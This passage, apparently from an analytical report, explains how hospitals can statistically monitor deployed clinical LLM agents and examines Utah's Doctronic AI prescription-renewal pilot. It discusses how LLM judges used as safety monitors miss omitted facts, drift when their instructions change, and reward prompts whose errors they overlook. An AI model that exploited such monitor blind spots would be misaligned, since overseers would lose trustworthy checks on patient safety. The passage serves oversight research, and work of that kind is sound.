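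This removes one reason for the expected error R_t to rise when the mix of messages P changes, but others remain. The blood-pressure agent's error nearly doubled when harder messages became more common, although the agent was no worse at either kind of message. New guidelines and provider updates can also raise the error, and the LENS results suggest that small fine-tuned models, at least, can perform worse when their users change. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a yearly recalibration alone and has to measure the error, without knowing in advance whether it has risen or fallen.

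### Grouping tools by what they have in common

Kellogg and colleagues sort abilities into three families:

| Family | Abilities | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming content | Summarising, extracting information, classifying, simplifying, translating | Discharge summaries, medical coding, sorting patients' messages |
| Clinical knowledge | Clinical reasoning, finding documents | Decision support, literature searches |
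| Control of the system | Checking facts, refusing unsafe requests, monitoring tone | Auditing another model's output |

One tool can use several abilities. The blood-pressure agent, for example, classifies messages by urgency, finds guideline passages, reasons about medicines and writes the answer in plain words. For each ability, the hospital would track measures such as accuracy, stability when the input changes, differences between patient groups, how much staff edit the output, and cost. It would pool results from all the tools that share both an ability and a base model. If one base model has a fault, the hospital should also check related models, since many models are trained on similar text.

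Kellogg and colleagues illustrate the benefit of pooling error reports with a hypothetical hospital that uses an LLM for three kinds of summary: hospital stays, recorded visits and discharge instructions for patients. Each tool occasionally leaves something out, but too rarely for anyone to notice a pattern. When the hospital pools the reports, it finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. Adding one step that shortens the input fixes all three tools.

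The gain from pooling outputs depends on how many outputs clinicians review. Suppose they review 130 from each of three tools and accept omissions in 2%, but the true rate has doubled to 4% in every tool. With a false-alarm rate of about 5%, a test of one tool has a 42% chance of detecting the change, and a single test of all 390 outputs has a 78% chance. Three separate tests would produce at least one alarm about 80% of the time, but their combined false-alarm rate would be 14%. If the hospital made them strict enough to lower that rate to 5%, they would detect the change only 60% of the time. Pooling therefore helps, but less than the example of the invented hospital suggests.

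### When pooling hides a fault

Pooling replies from several clinics makes a change at only one of them harder to detect. Suppose ten clinics use the blood-pressure agent equally, and its error rate rises from 2% to 8% at one of them because a supplier has changed that clinic's record system. The overall rate rises only to 2.6%. A test of 390 replies pooled from all ten clinics would detect this about 22% of the time. Testing about 70 replies from the affected clinic alone would give an 80% chance of detecting it, but nobody knows in advance which clinic to choose. Testing 70 replies from every clinic would mean reviewing 700, and ten tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

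*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a 2026 review, warns that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, device generation or patient group. Kellogg and colleagues include differences between groups among their measures for every ability. Comparing groups requires enough reviewed cases from each one.

The proposal is a framework and includes no data from a working hospital. Under it, some tools still need individual monitoring whatever the cost, such as a model that recommends treatment with no clinician checking it. An agent that answers patients directly probably belongs in this group.

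### Four signals and what each misses

| Signal | What it can reveal | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | New kinds of message, missing record fields | The same day | Whether the replies are any worse |
| Reference set | A change in the agent's answers to fixed cases | The next run | New kinds of message; agreed answers that are out of date |
| Clinician review of sampled live replies | The error rate on current messages, judged by current medicine | Weeks | Rare errors; symptoms the patient never mentioned |
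| Patient outcomes and complaints | Harm that reached someone | Hours to months | Near misses; harm that nobody connects with the agent |

A hospital can track input statistics without a clinician. The renamed medicines field that led to the dangerous advice about salt substitutes would show up within hours as a jump in prompts with an empty medicine list. Kellogg and colleagues also suggest tracking the length of prompts and the time and cost of each reply, since a sudden shift in these can be a sign that the model has changed. But none of these numbers would change if a new guideline made half the agent's advice on starting treatment wrong.

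Outcomes are the most important signal and usually among the slowest to arrive. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of hospital AI after release, compares how long it takes to learn the correct answers for systems already in use. For Epic's sepsis model, transfers to intensive care are known within hours or days and deaths within days, but confirming sepsis from billing codes or chart review typically takes days or weeks. Transfers also depend on hospital policy, so they can rise even when patients are no sicker. In the meantime, the hospital can monitor missing data, how often alerts fire and how quickly staff respond.

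Patients can complain only if they know something went wrong. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, points out that patients often cannot see the AI tools a health system uses, which makes it harder for them to report safety problems. Patients can see the blood-pressure agent, but a woman who gets a fluent, outdated answer from it has no reason to complain.

Staff behaviour is an unreliable substitute for all four, even though software can count edits and accepted drafts at no extra cost. As the UW Health drafts showed, use can fall while ratings improve.

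### How many replies clinicians must review

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should treat monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests with known error rates. They write about prediction models and leave LLMs to later work, but the same approach applies to an LLM once a clinician has graded each reply right or wrong.

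One test asks whether the data have changed. Its starting assumption, the null hypothesis, is that the distribution p is the same before release (t0) and now (t1):

H0: p_t0 = p_t1

Another asks whether performance M has fallen by more than a tolerable amount τ:

H0: M_t0 − M_t1 ≤ τ, against H1: M_t0 − M_t1 > τ

A third version compares current performance with a fixed minimum. The clinic raises an alarm only when the results would be unlikely if the null hypothesis were true. It can still raise a false alarm or miss a real change. The test's power is the chance of detecting a real change of a given size.

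For the blood-pressure agent, suppose the clinic accepts an error rate of p0 = 2% and wants to know if the rate has reached p1 = 4%. It allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, looks only for a rise, and wants 80% power. The number of replies to review is approximately

n = [ 1.645 × √(p0(1 − p0)) + 0.842 × √(p1(1 − p1)) ]² / (p1 − p0)²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. This gives (0.230 + 0.165)² / 0.0004, or about 390 replies. At 50 a week, the clinic needs about eight weeks. It would expect about 8 wrong replies among the 390 at the accepted rate and 16 at the doubled rate, and it would raise the alarm at 13. If the agent answers 1,000 messages a week, patients will have received about 160 extra wrong replies by then.

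To detect a doubling of the error rate, a clinic needs to review enough messages to expect about eight errors at the accepted rate, so changes in rare errors take much longer to detect. If the accepted rate for missed emergencies is one in 1,000 messages, detecting a rise to two in 1,000 takes about 8,000 reviewed messages, or about three years at 50 a week. A clinic can't wait that long, so it has to review extra messages that mention urgent symptoms and report them separately from the random sample.

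The same calculation applies to complaints. If a model answers 1,000 messages a week and 2% of its replies are wrong, it sends 20 wrong replies. If one in 50 of those leads to a complaint, the clinic gets one complaint every two and a half weeks. It would need about 20 weeks of complaints to detect a doubling of the error rate.

All of this assumes the reviewers are right. If they wrongly fail 2% of good replies, an agent with a 2% error rate will appear to have one of about 4%. The clinicians who set the accepted rate therefore need to do the later reviews too, or at least the later reviewers need to use the same written criteria.

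To save clinicians' time, Dolin and colleagues suggest replacing their grades with measures such as billing codes or early outcomes that predict later ones, but note that the link between these measures and the truth can weaken. They also point to methods that choose the most informative cases for review while keeping the false-alarm rate valid.

### Checking every week instead of every eight

A clinic that runs the 390-reply test six times a year has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁶) if nothing changes. Checking the running total every week and stopping at the first result past the usual 5% significance threshold would make false alarms even more common, because each check adds another chance of one.

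Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the data. In a sequential probability ratio test, the clinic updates a score after every reviewed reply. A wrong reply adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693, because such a reply is twice as likely at a 4% error rate as at 2%. A correct reply adds ln(0.96/0.98), or about −0.021. The clinic raises the alarm if the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, and accepts the 2% rate if it falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. Five wrong replies among the first 38 would trigger the alarm in the first week. If the first 76 replies were all correct, the clinic would accept the 2% rate.

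An agent in daily use needs monitoring that continues after an all-clear. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart uses the same scoring but never lets the total drop below zero, so a long run of good replies cannot offset a new run of bad ones:

C_n = max(0, C_(n−1) + w_n)

Here w_n is 0.693 for a wrong reply and −0.021 for a right one, and the alarm sounds when C_n passes a chosen threshold. The table gives approximate results for the clinic's 2% standard.

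| Method | Average replies reviewed, error rate 4% | Average replies reviewed, error rate 10% | False alarms, error rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single test | 390 | 390 | 5% of tests |
| Sequential test | 260 | 60 | 4% of tests |
| CUSUM, threshold 3 | 290 | 60 | One in 15 months |
| CUSUM, threshold 4 | 410 | 80 | One in nearly 4 years |

When the error rate doubles, the sequential test saves the clinic about two and a half weeks on average, though like the single test it misses the change about one time in five. The saving is much larger for a severe fault. If the error rate jumps to 10%, a running score reveals it in little more than a week, while waiting for 390 replies takes eight weeks.

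Medicine has used both methods to monitor doctors. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites CUSUM charts of surgeons' results that adjust for how ill each patient was. It also cites sequential tests that researchers applied in hindsight to deaths in heart surgery at Bristol and among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of them. Adjusting for difficulty would help with the blood-pressure agent too, because a month with more complicated messages could otherwise set off the alarm.

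### When the LLM judge changes

If each review takes three minutes, reviewing 50 replies a week takes a clinician two and a half hours. That is manageable for one agent but not for 20, so hospitals turn to LLM judges. Kellogg and colleagues recommend two tiers, in which a judge screens many outputs cheaply and people read the ones it flags.

How well a language model works as a judge depends heavily on the task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that judges often had moderate to strong agreement with experts where this was checked, but that reliability varied widely. Judges may favour longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, or the output of related models. They are particularly weak at spotting omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that judges of eight designs did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical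 note from the same note with a fact removed. A judge could therefore pass a reply that no longer includes advice on when to call an ambulance.

High overall agreement with clinicians can hide a judge's failure to catch unsafe notes. In an example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge and clinicians disagree on 10 of 100 notes because the judge misses five unsafe notes and wrongly flags five safe ones. If the five missed notes were the only unsafe ones, the judge would have caught none of them despite 90% agreement. A second tier of reviewers who read only flagged notes would never see the missed ones, so clinicians also have to read a random sample of the notes the judge passes.

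The judge can also drift, because its provider may update the underlying model or someone may edit its instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-writing tools, cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. So if the blood-pressure agent's pass rate falls from 96% to 90%, the clinic cannot tell from that number alone whether the agent has got worse or the judge has become stricter.

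Two further measurements help to separate these. First, the clinic has the judge rescore a fixed set of old replies that clinicians have already graded. Because the replies do not change, any shift in their scores beyond ordinary random variation must come from the judge. (The agent's own reference set stores patients' messages, which the agent answers afresh each time.) Second, clinicians who cannot see the judge's verdicts grade a random sample of new replies.

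| Judge's scores on old graded replies | Clinicians' grades on new replies | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Steady | The judge has changed |
| Steady | Worse | The agent, the patients or the medical evidence has changed |
| Changed | Worse | The judge has changed, and so has at least one of the others |
| Steady | Steady | Chance, or new messages that the judge handles differently |

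The clinicians' part of this check takes as long as any other review, so the clinic may know within an hour that the judge has changed but need weeks to confirm that the agent has not. The old replies also become less useful as patients' messages change, because they can't show whether the judge still works on the new messages. If the judge and the agent run on the same base model, one provider update can change both on the same day.

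Abou Mrad and colleagues propose tracking how often clinicians disagree with the judge, using a CUSUM chart or a sequential test. They also warn against using the judge's scores both to choose a new prompt and to show that it is better. Choosing prompts this way favours those whose errors the judge overlooks.

### The forced-choice panel

Laboratories regularly test samples with known values to check that their machines' readings have not changed. Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models*, tried to build a similar check for chatbots. Harada prompts a model to imagine two things as solid blocks of the same size and choose the harder one. Ten items are materials, from marshmallow to steel, and five are ideas that arise in sensitive conversations with patients: life, kindness, silence, justice and death.

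Harada put 190 such pairs to ChatGPT 5.4 on March 25, 2026, through the ordinary consumer website. A Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into a scale. It gives each item a score s so that

Pr(i is chosen over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

and Harada then stretched the scores so that marshmallow was 0 and steel 100. Kindness came out at 13.7, justice at 75.9 and death at 87.2. All 64 repeated comparisons gave the same winner both times. Changing the tone or language of the surrounding text reversed none of 36 pairs, while a more substantial change to the prompt reversed three. A model on a local computer was less consistent, repeating its choice in 58 of 64 pairs and rating a polycarbonate sheet harder than steel.

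A hospital could rerun the panel after an update and look for items whose positions had changed. The test needs no access to the model's internals, and software can read the answers. But Harada tested ChatGPT in only one session and did not measure drift, so nobody knows whether the panel would detect an update or how often it would raise a false alarm. In an earlier pilot with the same five ideas, silence scored 50 on the hardness scale instead of 21, and life ranked above kindness instead of below it. Readings are therefore comparable only if the items and wording stay fixed.

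Hardness ratings also haven't been linked to patient care. Harada describes hardness as an artificial metaphor and says a shift should only prompt a closer look. A model could still rate the hardness of kindness at 13.7 after it had stopped alerting nurses to fainting. Where a provider discloses token probabilities, the single-token checks from Chauvin and colleagues already detect changes in real services. A hospital would learn more from a panel built from clinical choices, such as which of two messages needs a nurse sooner.

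### What hospitals do in practice

Published evidence suggests that most hospitals do far less than this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 systematic review emphasizing the US, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess the accuracy of their AI and 51.4% had no protocol for assessing bias. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

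In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (November 2026), Yesil reported on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system afterwards. Yesil does not name the review, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies. Yesil concludes that oversight vanishes once the software goes live, but the studies don't establish this, because a hospital may monitor a tool without publishing the fact.

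Evidence about patients is even scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and journals for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. For the other devices, hospitals have no measured benefit to compare with their own patients' results.

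Hospitals that want to improve their monitoring have little guidance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2024 review, found 39 sources on the subject. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and the only guideline gave little detail on which measures or statistical methods to use. Research on agents has the same gap. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating AI agents in medicine and other fields, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether an agent's behaviour stays valid over time. Most of the hospital evidence concerns clinical AI in general, so the share of LLM agents under regular review is unknown.

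BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that regulators recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs, but that many clinicians already have little time or attention to spare. Reading a smaller sample of replies carefully is better than approving every reply in a hurry.

### Alarm, shutdown and return to use

An alarm helps patients only if somebody is responsible for acting on it. Agyei (2026) finds in *Beyond the algorithm* that responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI is often unclear. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises four conditions clinicians need for real oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A nurse who spots a dangerous reply but has to email the vendor to stop the next one lacks a practical way to intervene.

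Abou Mrad and colleagues name three events that should prompt a review: a monitoring score crossing its threshold, the return of a known failure, and a report of serious harm. A hypothetical plan for the blood-pressure agent might assign them as follows.

| Event | Who hears of it | First step |
|---|---|---|
| The CUSUM score passes 3 | The clinic's medical lead and the vendor, within a day | Read the wrong replies together and look for a common cause |
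| An urgent case in the reference set fails again | The same people, at once | Restore the last version that passed |
| The agent misses an emergency in a real patient | The nurse in charge, at once | Switch the agent off and contact other patients with similar messages |

In this plan, the nurse in charge can switch the agent off without anyone's permission, but only the medical lead can switch it on again. A needless shutdown means a day of extra phone calls for the clinic, which is much less harmful than a second missed emergency. The vendor can restore an old template within minutes, but it can't restore a base model that the provider has retired.

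A hospital can safely switch off a model only if staff or another system can take over its work, including answering messages that arrive overnight. Kellogg and colleagues recommend a backup for every critical function and regular practice without AI so that staff keep their skills. Abou Mrad and colleagues add that turning off a judge that blocks unsafe replies or directs urgent cases may remove a safeguard, so hospitals should test the fallback before release.

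The repair may not require a new model. Kellogg and colleagues would first try changing the prompt, the tools or the document library, and they warn that a fix for one tool may not work for another that has the same fault.

Restarting the agent requires a different test from the one that stopped it. During normal use, the clinic assumes that the error rate is acceptable until reviews show otherwise. After a shutdown, it should assume that the rate is too high until reviews show otherwise, because a few good replies prove very little. To show that the error rate is below 4%, with a 5% risk of being wrong and an 80% chance of passing if the true rate is 2%, clinicians would have to review about 480 replies and find no more than 12 wrong. The repaired agent can draft these replies to live messages without any risk to patients, as long as nobody sends them. If the fault concerned emergencies,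 the clinic would also need to test the agent on new urgent messages like the one it missed.

Abou Mrad and colleagues set similar conditions for any change guided by a judge's scores. They want assessors to compare the new version directly with the old one, on cases not used in the repair, without knowing which version wrote which reply. The clinic has to set the passing mark beforehand. Cases used to guide a revision no longer count as independent evidence, so a second failed attempt calls for new cases. For broad, high-risk changes that are hard to reverse, they also want a trial in normal clinical work. The blood-pressure agent could return with a nurse approving every reply before it answers alone, the same order as in Utah's prescription-renewal pilot.

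## Utah's prescription-renewal pilot: physician review first, autonomy later

Since January 2026, Utah residents have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI agent from Doctronic, a health technology company. Physicians check every decision at first. The state plans for them to check fewer as evidence of safety builds up, though that evidence will come from the agent as it was when they checked it.

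### From pill bottle to pharmacy

Doctronic described the agent in a proposal that forms Schedule B of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title. A patient proves her identity through an outside verification company and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The agent reads the drug and dose from the photo and compares them with her record in Surescripts, a network that tracks dispensed prescriptions. If the record shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the agent passes the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and whether she has side effects, allergies, new illnesses or other medicines. It also asks whether she has had the blood tests the drug requires. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the request to a physician. It may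 not start a new drug or change a dose. A renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

Schedule C lists the 192 drugs the agent may renew, in nine classes that range from vitamins to blood thinners. The state says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that it also excludes treatments for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Despite the laboratory exclusion, the list includes levothyroxine, for the thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, both of which need blood tests for safe use, according to Nonalgorithmic. It also includes spironolactone, which can raise potassium levels.

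Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for letting software authorise these renewals. Other laws still apply, including any federal rules on medical devices, and patients can still sue. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Deseret News (2026) reported the state's announcement on January 6. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still running in November, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

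Doctronic had little evidence about renewals before the launch. It said publicly that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. That figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, which both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote. The agent's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of those visits. An urgent-care visit starts with a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on what has changed since a physician last saw the patient.

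### The three phases in Schedule B

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, Doctronic also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the whole system's performance once a year.

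Press accounts of the phases differ from Schedule B. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, after which the agent handles that class alone. Fortune (2026) also gives 250 per category, followed by a 10% sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the 10% sample in phase two, where Schedule B requires a review of every decision. The Office's director can amend the proposal in writing, so a later amendment may explain some of these differences. Reviewing 250 decisions in each of the nine classes would mean 2,250 reviews before the agent could act alone in all of them, nine times as many as Schedule B requires.

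Schedule B lists the measures for each phase, including how often the agent approves a request and how often physicians agree, but it sets no passing mark for any of them, so an agreement rate of 85% would not breach it. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said the agent must show "consistent safety" before each new phase begins, but they did not say how they would measure it.

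### What Doctronic must report each month

The agreement requires monthly reports to the Office, which must include:

- the number of renewal requests the agent accepted and the number it denied
- how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed
- users' complaints
- trends that Doctronic's own physicians have noticed
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, with personal details removed
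- impact analyses, "technology assessments" and anything else the Office asks for

Doctronic must also report its results for each phase and any patient harm it learns of. A final report is due within 30 days of the agreement's end.

The agreement rates are the most useful item for detecting drift. If physicians agreed with 95% of acceptances one month and 85% the next, the Office could ask what had changed. The drop could come from a provider update or from more requests for blood thinners. The Office would have trouble finding the cause from the reports alone, because the list doesn't explicitly include the version of the model or prompt, or the mix of drugs requested. "Technology assessments" might cover the version, but the pilot agreement doesn't define the term.

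### Changes to the agent after the review

Neither the agreement nor Schedule B requires Doctronic to notify the state or repeat any physician review when it changes the agent's base model or prompt, though changes to the medicine list are more restricted.

| What changes | Notice to the state | Renewed physician review |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Not required | Not required |
| Prompt | Not required | Not required |
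| Medicine list | Needs written approval | Not required |
| Clinical rules | Only if the written proposal has to change | Not required |

Doctronic could therefore replace the base model the day after the 250th patient. Physicians would still review the new model's decisions in phase two, but only after the prescriptions had gone out. In phase three they would review at most a tenth of the decisions.

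Schedule B provides for regular updates to the clinical rules as medical evidence develops, and for using patients' outcomes in the agent's training. Both are sensible, but the agreement has no rule for deciding which changes send the agent back to an earlier phase.

The Office could add one without a new law, because it can require further safeguards and end the agreement at any time for any reason. Michelle Mello of Stanford raised the general problem in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal. According to the summary in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she warned that once a health system has accepted a tool, its vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

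### What 250 reviewed cases can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^250. The largest p that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n for n cases.

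| Cases reviewed with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So a phase one with no serious errors is compatible with as many as 120 in the next 10,000 renewals. The true rate may be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to establish that. An agent that makes one serious error per 1,000 renewals would have a 78% chance of making none in 250. If physicians found one serious error among the 250, the upper bound on the error rate would rise to about 1.9%.

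The bound covers all the drugs together, and 250 patients spread over 192 drugs leave very few cases for most drugs. If five of the 250 took the blood thinner apixaban and all five renewals were sound, the upper bound for apixaban alone would be 45%. Reviewing 250 decisions in every drug class, as some press accounts describe, would test the riskier drugs much better.

Repeat customers weaken the evidence further if physicians count requests instead of patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. Two requests from the same patient involve the same medical history, so reviewers learn less from them than from requests by two different patients.

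All of these bounds assume that the agent stays the same and that later patients resemble the earlier ones. The early users may well be unusual. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that it does not know how people who choose the service differ from other patients, and it cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. If more of those adults use the agent, it will handle more patients whom no physician has examined recently, and the bound from the first 250 will not apply to them.

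### Results through September 2026

The state's first update came after about three months. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, officials said they had received two monthly reports and no report of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its agent and physicians disagreed, none of them higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". The Office did not yet have solid evidence of any benefit, because most measurements of benefit come in later phases.

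In May the state published results for the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Per 1,000 cases, the published percentages work out as follows.

| What the agent did | Physicians' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First wanted more information, second agreed with the agent | 43 |
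| | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalated to a physician (280) | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

Doctronic's public claim of 97% agreement combines the first two rows. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician then reviewed only the remaining 9%, and the company counted a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it, so the second review could only raise the figure. The 91% is the fairer measure of how often one physician would have signed what the agent recommended.

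The last row gives Doctronic a reason to change the agent. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If it converted all 87 overly cautious escalations into renewals, approvals would rise from 720 to 807 per 1,000. But the agent would have difficulty approving those 87 without also approving some of the 193 that physicians wanted to see. If it approved a tenth of the 193, another 19 patients per 1,000 would get a renewal without the physician's attention they needed, nearly as many as the 22 renewals that neither physician accepted. The state seems less eager than the company to make the agent less cautious. In its data sheet, which TechTarget quotes, the Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was not rushing to reduce it.

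The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. In October the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the public radio station KUER published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the data, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the agent completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter at most.

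The 72% from the spring and the figures for that quarter cover different sets of cases, so comparing them does not show that the agent got worse. The 72% is a share of cases in which the agent reached a decision, while the 2,317 requests probably include people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that is not on the list. A physician also had to authorise every renewal in phase one, so for most of the quarter "completed" cannot mean that the agent acted alone.

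The same October data include 13 renewals with safety concerns, where both reviewing physicians disagreed with the agent. Nonalgorithmic does not give the number of renewals reviewed, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. If all 13 came from the fewer than 600 renewals that the agent completed, the rate was above 2%. It is also unclear whether the two physicians worked for Doctronic or were among the ten volunteer clinicians the state has recruited to check the company's figures. A safety concern is not necessarily a serious error, but 13 of them are a good reason to finish the outside check before phase two. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events, though it can count only those that are reported.

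### The medical board's objections

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every refill calls for a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which are on the pilot's drug list and become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

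The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It said a physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. It added that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that the agent must escalate complex cases, and that the Office could cancel the pilot if safety fell short. It invited the board to review the data on how often physicians agreed with the agent.

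This is a good answer for phase one, but it does not settle the medical board's objection to later phases, when a physician will see a renewal after the fact or not at all. The American College of Physicians (2026) shared the concern and in June urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that the five-member board overseeing the pilot consisted of AI specialists and had no doctors. The Office has since formed a working group with the medical board.

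### Data the agent does not see

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues made a more specific criticism in JAMA Internal Medicine in August, which Nonalgorithmic quotes. They found nothing in the public documents to show that the agent has access to a patient's laboratory results or physicians' notes, and wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

A hypothetical patient takes spironolactone, and her kidneys have begun to fail. Her last blood test showed high potassium, but the clinic has not reached her yet and she feels well. The agent asks whether she has had her blood tests, and she truthfully says yes. Surescripts shows the usual dose, so the agent renews the drug, as its rules allow.

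A reviewing physician might not catch this either. The 97% figure is the share of renewals that a physician found appropriate based on the information the agent had gathered, so any test result missing from that information was missing for the physician too. But according to TechTarget, the first physicians who withheld agreement wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that the renewal was safe.

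The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had considered the problem in May. In its memorandum, the Office accepted that a full health record would support a better decision than Surescripts, which may still show a drug as active after a doctor has stopped it, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. But it noted that ordinary renewals often involve no more information. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. The Office therefore decided against requiring access to health records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or take a free video visit, and record why any decline.

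The comparison with ordinary practice is fair up to a point. A hurried doctor who has the record open can still look at the potassium result, and the agent cannot. The Office also relied on the claim that the list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most, yet in the same memorandum it proposed new requirements for several drugs that had stayed on it:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and others like it.
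- Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the agent should ask about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs. Current laboratory values should be on file, and the patient should see a physician at about 90 days.
- Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, should see a physician at 60 days and then every quarter.
- Patients on the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

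These would be improvements, but they would change the agent in the middle of phase one. A physician's approval of a blood-thinner renewal in March would then be weak evidence about a renewal that followed the new questions.

### Whether the agent has drifted

The published results don't show whether Doctronic's agent has drifted. The spring results combine five months into single percentages, and the October figures combine nine. An agent whose agreement rate fell steadily from 95% to 87% could have the same overall rate, 91%, as one that never changed. The Office should be able to check for drift, because its agreement with Doctronic entitles it to monthly rates.

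For now, the pilot is better understood as a test of safeguards against drift. The strongest safeguards are fixed limits on what the agent may do. It cannot renew a drug outside Schedule C or raise a dose, and the state says hard stops prevent it from dispensing controlled substances. If ordinary software enforces these limits, a change to the model or prompt will not remove them. Pharmacists can also see that a renewal came from an AI system and send it to a physician.

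The phase-three sample is a weaker safeguard at the present volume. Patients made about 257 requests a month through September. Even if every request became a renewal, a 5–10% sample would give physicians only 13 to 26 to review each month. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% takes about 390 reviews, which would require 15 to 30 months, and sequential tests would shorten this only somewhat. Oskowitz told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the service in its first year. At 3,000 renewals a month, the same percentage would produce 390 reviews within three months, but many more patients would be exposed in the meantime. While the service is small, a fixed minimum number of reviews per month would protect patients better than a percentage.

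Schedule B also provides for an LLM judge to review every conversation, but it does not mention a fixed set of graded cases for checking the judge.

Phase one could supply such a set for both the agent and the judge. Doctronic must log every decision, and physicians have graded each one. The company could run the same cases through every new version of the agent and have physicians review any decision that changed. This would catch a new version that started renewing prescriptions physicians had told the old one not to renew. It would not test whether the new version asks patients the right questions, because the stored answers are to the old version's questions.

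### The October expansion and a draft law

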